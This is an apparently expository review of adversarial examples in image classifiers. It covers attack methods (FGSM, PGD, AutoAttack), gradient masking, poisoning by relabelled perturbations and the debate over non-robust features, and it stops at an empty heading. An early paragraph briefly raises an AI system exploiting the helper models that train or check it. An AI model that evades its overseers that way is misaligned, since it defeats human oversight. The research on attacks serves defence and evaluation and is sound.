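# Learning robust features instead of training end to end on labels: arguments, alternatives and evidence

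## Adversarial perturbations and the case against end-to-end supervised training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model err. In image recognition, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and called the altered images adversarial examples. They could produce one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of different photographs as ostriches after such changes.

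Researchers still disagree about what makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, with all parts of the network adjusted together and accuracy on the labels as the only goal. One explanation is that this training teaches a network to rely on cues that predict the label well but break under tiny changes to the input, and that another kind of training would find sturdier cues. The question also matters for AI safety. Many alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a more capable system, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that these proposals fail if that system can exploit its helpers.

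### How a network learns from labels

A neural network might sort colour photographs into a thousand categories. It receives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), scaled between 0 and 1. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. The last layer produces one score per category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

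Training sets the weights. They start out random. The training program feeds in photographs that people have labelled and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves every weight a little the opposite way. Many thousands of repetitions follow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

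$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

over images $x$ and their labels $y$. End-to-end supervised training means adjusting all layers together to reduce the error on human-given labels.

Such a network can be divided into two parts. The encoder is everything up to the last layer or so, and it turns a photograph into a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers, called the representation. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into scores. A feature is any quantity that the network computes from its input and uses for prediction, so it need not be a single entry of the vector. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, and found that the images for a given combination looked as much alike as the images for a given unit.

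The cut also lets researchers train the two parts separately. In linear probing, they freeze the encoder and train only a new linear head on labels, which tests how much the existing features can do. In fine-tuning, they continue training the encoder along with the head. The difference matters when someone credits an encoder with robustness, because the features tested after fine-tuning are no longer quite the ones that the original training produced.

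### Small changes that add up

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input number. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, common for small images, lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness).

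Why should such changes matter at all? Take the simplest possible model, a score that is just a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 4/255, or about 0.016. Changing one input moves the score by less than 0.0002. But the attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that all of them push the same way:

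$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 23.6$$

If the signs are random, the pushes mostly cancel. The total then typically has a size of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.06$$

The worst change therefore has about 388 times the effect of a typical random change of the same size per pixel, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The worst change would eliminate a 10-point lead for "cat" over "dog", while a typical random change would leave "cat" well ahead.

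Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. They also tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and full ink is 1. Random noise does far less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, people could hardly read the digits, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations chosen to cause errors, averaging only about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

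That contrast is a good reason to distinguish several kinds of robustness. Image corruption means blur, noise, fog and similar changes that nobody has tuned against the model. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. Distribution shift is any difference between training and test data that no attacker chose. A model can handle all of these well and still fail against a worst-case perturbation, as the linear score does, so good results on corrupted or unusual photographs are weak evidence that a model resists attacks.

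The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's design and weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know these and has to work from the network's outputs or build adversarial examples on another network, which often fool the attacked network too.

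Small norm-bounded perturbations are more a research convenience than a model of real attacks. Real attackers aren't limited to them and can, for example, put stickers on a stop sign. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls these perturbations a toy game, useful because an image close to a labelled one presumably has the same label, so the attacked images don't need new labels. Goodfellow argues that, for this purpose, the bound $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class.

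### How attackers search

Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them behave almost as if they were, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The attacker can compute it with the same machinery that training uses. As Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, puts the parallel, training uses the gradient to find good weights, and an attack uses it to find a bad perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

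$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For a linear classifier with two classes this is exactly the worst perturbation. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step would leave it:

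$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj is the pulling back. The search often begins at a random point within the budget.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy, on unaltered test images, was 87.3%, and its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy is defined as the accuracy when every test input receives the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search every possibility in a large network, so each measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack may lower.

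Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to standardise the search for adversarial perturbations. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without built-in randomness and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, it was more than 10 percentage points lower. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench relies on it, as *Neither Adversarial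 Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes.

### Robustness that is not there

The largest of those gaps are caused by gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that arises because an attack cannot find a useful gradient, although adversarial examples exist nearby. Rounding alone can cause it. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, shrinks towards zero as the probability the network assigns to the correct class approaches 1. If that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions.

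Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model from Pang and colleagues. Its accuracy was 93.52% on clean images and 89.48% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0.00% when they switched to a loss that ignores the overall scale of the model's scores. Gradients can vanish unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots, and traces them to limited numerical precision.

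Other defences break gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masking gradients. Some contained a step with no proper derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. To get round the missing derivative, Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. To handle the randomness, they averaged over many draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

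They also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny input changes switch units on and off and make the gradient useless for finding attacks. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this defence. In Croce and Hein's tests, one gradient-based attack failed on every image, but Square Attack, which uses no gradient, cut accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks together cut it to 18.50%.

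A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which a person designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. A robustness claim based on FGSM or a short run of PGD deserves much less weight than one that has held up against both AutoAttack and a serious adaptive attack.

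### Two scores that can disagree

Papers usually report robust accuracy next to clean accuracy, but some compare models by the percentage drop from clean to robust accuracy. Ranking models by this drop can reverse their order by robust accuracy, as Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 show. The second is another model from Pang and colleagues, and the third row adds a hypothetical classifier that labels every image a cat.

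| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Drop as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 80.89% | 43.48% | 46.2% |
| Always "cat" | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The model from Mądry and colleagues ranks first by robust accuracy but last by percentage drop, where the useless classifier ranks first. Percentage drop favors models that had little accuracy to lose. This can distort comparisons between training methods, because features learned without labels often give lower clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at a stated perturbation budget, reported with clean accuracy, is a safer measure.

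Robustness results also need to state the perturbation budget and norm. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that R-FGSM, a training method that uses one-step attacks, has 43.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and 0.00% at 12/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) found a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points when testing under several norms, which single-norm reports had not shown.

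### The argument in four premises

The case for learning robust features by some means other than end-to-end training on labels breaks down into four claims.

1. Much adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but which an attacker can reverse within the budget.
2. End-to-end training on labels is what makes networks rely on such features.
3. Some other kind of training yields features that are both predictive and stable.
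4. A classifier built on stable features is itself stable.

The claim about non-robust features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle. Even a linear score can be such a feature. If the sum of its 150,528 small contributions tracks the label, the score is useful on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can overturn it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* also notes that these features occur in linear models. The claim is that non-robust features explain much of the vulnerability, so there may be other causes too.

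Premise 2 is based on the training objective's omission of robustness. The loss is an average over unperturbed images, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that standard supervised training does not specify that the learned function should resist adversarial examples. Mądry argues in his slides that if the only goal is test accuracy, every predictive feature is a good one, so networks will learn brittle features too unless someone restricts which features they may use. *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* describes this as the view that supervised learning has a fundamental deficit.

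This shows that training on labels permits brittle features, but not that labels are to blame, since an objective without labels that also averages over unaltered images would permit them too. The network from Mądry and colleagues in the table is a counterexample, since it learned end to end from labels, using training images with perturbations chosen to raise the loss. Supporting premise 2 would therefore require evidence that networks trained on labels are more brittle than similar networks trained on something else, when neither kind was trained on adversarial images.

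*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) addresses whether better features can be had (premise 3). It proposes finding stable features first and considering classification afterwards. One example shows when a stable feature must exist. Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most $4\epsilon$ apart and points in different clusters at least $10\epsilon$ apart. If we link any two points within $6\epsilon$ of each other, moving every point by $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $2\epsilon$, so no link within a cluster breaks and none forms between clusters. Cluster membership is then a perfectly stable feature, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that it will help predict the label. In their experiments the features supported accurate classifiers, though the only adversarial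 examples they tested were made on other models, which is a fairly mild test.

Early evidence from features learned without labels was not encouraging. In an early case of probing, Szegedy and colleagues trained a car detector on top of a frozen network that had learned from about ten million unlabelled video images. They could still make it miss cars with changes that were hard to see. On handwritten digits, completely fooling a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network that learns by reconstructing its input) took an average distortion of 0.086, not much more than the 0.058 and 0.065 needed for two networks trained on labels. In a 2018 review of the field, Goodfellow said he had hoped that something simple and indirect would solve the problem, but reported that the best results so far came from optimising the robustness measure directly.

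The last step, from stable features to a stable classifier, is the nearest to a theorem. Garg and colleagues attach a condition to it: the classifier on top must be reasonably Lipschitz, meaning that its output cannot change by more than a modest multiple of the change in its input. For a linear head the reasoning is short. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of an image, and let $w$ be the head's weights for the correct class minus its weights for some rival class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the correct class's lead over that rival by at most

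$$\|w\| \cdot \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

with both sizes in the $\ell_2$ norm. If this is smaller than the lead for every rival, the prediction cannot change.

So a head with large weights can make a classifier fragile even when its encoder is good. The representation also has to be stable as a whole, relative to the distance between the classes. Stability in each separate feature is not enough, because small changes can add up across features as they do across inputs in the linear example. Suppose a representation has 2,048 features, the attacker can move each by at most 0.01, and the head gives each a weight of size 0.1. If the attacker can move them all at once in the worst direction, the score shifts by about 2, which may well exceed the lead.

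## Non-robust features: patterns that predict the label but break easily

Premise 1 is that much adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by building training sets in which only certain features could help a network learn. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of images or by overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training sample. Better training would gradually remove adversarial examples if they were only aberrations, but it would not stop a network from relying on patterns that really predict the label.

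### Definitions and a two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. They call any function $f$ from images to numbers a feature, once it is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

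$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature has $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

Non-robust features can arise even when nothing is wrong with the training. In a model with two Gaussian distributions, inputs of class $y = \pm 1$ have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The more likely class for an input $x$ is the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse covariance gives large weights to directions in which inputs of the same class vary little, even if the two means are close together in those directions.

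Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, a wide one with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and a narrow one with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The narrow input separates the classes better, since its means lie two standard deviations from zero. The best classifier gives the wide input a weight of 1 and the narrow input a weight of 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the point by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.2 can shift the narrow input's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which changes its correlation with the label from 0.89 to −0.89. The same distance lowers the wide input's correlation only from 0.71 to 0.57. Under attack, the best classifier's accuracy drops to 9.0%. A classifier that used the wide input alone would be right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% of the time under one.

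The vulnerable classifier is the most accurate one possible for this data, so neither overfitting nor a shortage of examples explains its weakness. The attacker's limit is set in $\ell_2$ distance, which ignores how much each input varies in the data. A step of 0.2 is small by that measure but is four standard deviations of the narrow input.

For small budgets, and after a slight simplification of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against an $\ell_2$ attacker leaves the learned means unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with

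$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The classifier then treats narrow directions as wider than they are. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$ in the example, the two weights become nearly equal. Clean accuracy falls to 86.4%, and accuracy under attack rises to 79.3%. Robustness need not always cost accuracy, though. Ilyas and colleagues also draw a data distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one.

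### A training set rebuilt from a robust network's features

To test whether photographs resemble this model, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That budget allows a change of about 2.3/255 to each of an image's 3,072 numbers.

They then rebuilt each training image $x$. Starting from a different, randomly chosen training image, they used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to alter its pixels until the robust network's representation of it came close to the representation of $x$:

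$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the robust network's encoder. They gave the rebuilt image $x_r$ the label of $x$, so the features that the robust network uses should still match the label. Everything else in the image is left over from the random starting image and should be unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network's encoder instead.

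| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust encoder | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard encoder | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on labels thus produced a partly robust network once the images had changed, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training procedure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result in *Discussion and Author Responses* to argue against any claim that a particular network design or optimiser always leads to vulnerability.

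Getting robustness this way still takes a lot of computation, because the robust source network must first be trained adversarially. Most of that network's robustness also failed to carry over to the network trained on the rebuilt images. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the loss to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, a network trained on rebuilt images scored 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

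Ilyas and colleagues tested the remaining robustness with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with another loss, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports that the robustness from training sets like theirs, including their own, is largely an artefact of gradient-based attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that this test left out data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes during training), which they found can matter a great deal. Using AutoAttack, they measured an accuracy of 18.93% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%, and 12.37% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. So some robustness survives a strong attack, but much less than adversarial training gives.

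### Adversarial images relabelled with the attacker's target

The other construction isolates the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, then used PGD to perturb every training image until the network assigned it a chosen target class, again limiting the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5. They then relabeled each image as its target class. For example, a picture of a cat might be labeled "deer" after a change too small for a person to notice. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

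In one version the target class was random, so the visible content of an image had no relation to its label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers, such as calling a deer a dog.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Target class | Accuracy with correct test labels | Accuracy with test labels shifted by one class |
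|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Standard | Next class | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Robust | Next class | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. For the network trained on next-class labels, every training image labelled "deer" showed a cat, yet on ordinary photographs the network gave the correct label much more often than the shifted one. Only the perturbations consistently linked its training images to the correct labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real deer. When the perturbations came from a robust network, which does not rely on such patterns, the new network learned the visible content and predicted the shifted labels instead. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, perturbations from a standard network gave corresponding accuracies of 87.9% for random targets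 and 64.4% for next-class targets.

In the random version, a network could still learn from robust features. Their correlation with the random labels starts at zero, so even a slight push from the perturbation makes it positive. The next-class version avoids this problem. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the next-class images. Robust features may therefore explain a fair part of the 63.3%, but they cannot explain the 43.7%.

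Eric Wallace raised a different objection in the same discussion, that the new network might just be copying the old one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. If it is copying features, they must be predictive, or it would do badly on real photographs. I find this reply convincing for the narrow claim that the perturbations contain predictive information.

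Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% and 33.4% for the two versions. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes the reverse experiment, in which images of dogs were perturbed towards "cat" but kept the label "dog". A network trained on them classified ordinary cat images as dogs.

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made on. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. Adversarial examples made on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, as we would expect if different networks learn similar fragile patterns.

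### Adversarial examples that carry no features

These experiments concern the perturbations that PGD happens to find. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can find others. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that fool the target network $f$ while the extra networks $f_i$ still give the correct answer. The attack minimises

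$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for PGD. But only 0.8% of its adversarial examples made a newly trained network predict the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. Training on the PGD images gave 23.7% accuracy with correct test labels, while training on images from Nakkiran's attack gave 2.5%. The attack's perturbations fool one network, but training on them doesn't help another network classify real images, so they fit the older idea of adversarial examples as bugs.

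A network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when the data has no non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white images, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier for this task withstands an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

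Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing bugs will not remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link between transfer and features, since training on examples that do not transfer also fails to teach a network those features. They also claim that networks rely more on non-robust cues than on robust ones when the two conflict, but this depends on the setting. It holds in their own next-class experiment (43.7% against 16.2%), but in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ version networks relied more on the visible content (40.4% against 23.7%).

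Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data and differs only on altered images, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Similarly, Goh found that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Both points weaken the definition more than they weaken the experiments, because if PGD had reversed only the useless part of such a feature, the network trained on next-class images would have had nothing correct to learn from.

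### How often attacks use non-robust features

Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is, if both exist. They train four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and average their output probabilities. Networks trained this way tend to learn similar features, so an adversarial example that also changes the average output has probably altered a feature of the data. If the average barely changes, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

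They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output, $x_{\text{src}}$ the original image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial one. The denominator is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that perturbing the cat image changes the networks' average output about as much as replacing it with a real deer would, while a value near 0 indicates a bug.

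One check on the metric applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes from training to adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time after these changes. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network under targeted PGD, the share of bugs fell steeply as the budget grew:

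| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta < 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations mostly exploit bugs, while at the common budget of 8/255, PGD relies almost entirely on features. An adversarially trained network resisted both kinds of attack. Altering its features took an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.61, compared with 0.38 for the standard network. This fits the finding in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features.

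Sharpness-aware minimisation, another training method, affects the two weaknesses differently. It looks for weights that can change slightly while hardly raising the loss. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%, but altering the network's features still took an average perturbation of 0.38.

The metric would wrongly count a quirk as a feature of the data if all five networks shared it because of their common design. It would also count a real feature as a bug if only one of them learned it. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between features and bugs, and warn that the method may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

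### Entangled features

Crawford and colleagues also used the metric to investigate why training on rebuilt images gives so much less robustness than adversarial training. In their replication, the network trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Their results count against one possible explanation, that the rebuilt images contain only robust features but leave the network open to bugs. If that were the reason, most successful attacks should have had a low $JS_\Delta$, but only 9.6% were below 0.10.

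The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to contain none. To check, Crawford and colleagues used its encoder to rebuild the training set once more. The new images looked like the random images they started from, as they do with a standard encoder, and showed little of their intended class. The researchers suggest that robust features are built from useful non-robust ones, so ordinary training can learn the non-robust components without learning the robust features they form.

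Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated statistical accidents. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on images rebuilt from robust encoders. If the two kinds of feature were separate, networks trained with permuted labels should have done worse than chance. These networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine-class ImageNet images, where chance is 11.1%, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

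The CIFAR-10 result is weak, and the finding from Crawford and colleagues makes both results harder to interpret. If rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, a network could score above chance by using those directly. Either way, an image does not divide neatly into a robust and a non-robust part. The division is even less clear because *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and offers this as a partial explanation of the relabelling results.

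### Medical images and unaltered photographs

Most of this evidence comes from small pictures of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five medical image collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound. They used 32 by 32 pixel images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

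Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images did well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the targets were random, part of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features, as in Goh's analysis.

Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.55% to 76.08%. Under AutoAttack, standard networks scored at most 0.04% on any collection, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on images with blur, noise and other corruptions in four of the five collections, raising it from 24.89% to 45.78% on the tissue slides. This improvement doesn't prove that non-robust features caused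 the corruption errors, because adversarial training changes too many other things about a network.

Features that help on average can still mislead on particular images, even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing two ResNet-50 networks on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. One network was standard, and the other was made robust by adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. On 5,002 photographs only the standard network was right, as expected from its higher accuracy. But on 2,140 photographs (4.3%), which the paper calls jammed, only the robust network was right.

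They then blurred the jammed photographs to remove the finest detail, and the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some recovery was inevitable, since the network started at 0% on this set by construction. Still, the same blurring lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so blurring does not help in general.

The misleading detail rarely has the same effect in other photographs. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it, the standard network gave the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing removed 738 photographs from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. Networks of different designs also had mostly different jammed sets, so the errors depend at least as much on the network as on the photograph. Any two networks disagree on some photographs, so non-robust features may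 not have caused all 2,140 errors.

### How much of premise 1 survives

The next-class experiment, its control with a robust network and the 2026 replication leave little doubt that ordinary images contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and that standard networks learn them.

It is less clear that these patterns cause much of the vulnerability. At 8/255, PGD exploits them in nearly every successful attack on a standard network, but this doesn't show that an attack needs them to succeed. At the same budget, Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with perturbations that carried almost no useful features. A network without non-robust features could therefore still be easy to fool, unless its training also removed the bugs, as adversarial training partly does.

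No one has shown how to filter non-robust features cleanly out of a dataset. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features taken from label-trained networks are of little use to self-supervised learners, so which features are useful may depend on the kind of training.

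## How training on labels could select brittle features

Premise 2 is that brittle features result from end-to-end training on labels. Objectives without labels can permit such features too, so the case against labels requires a mechanism that leads training towards brittle features when robust ones are available. Researchers have proposed several, some based on how little information a label carries and others on how gradient descent behaves once a network has nearly met its target, whether or not that target is a label.

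### How much information a label carries

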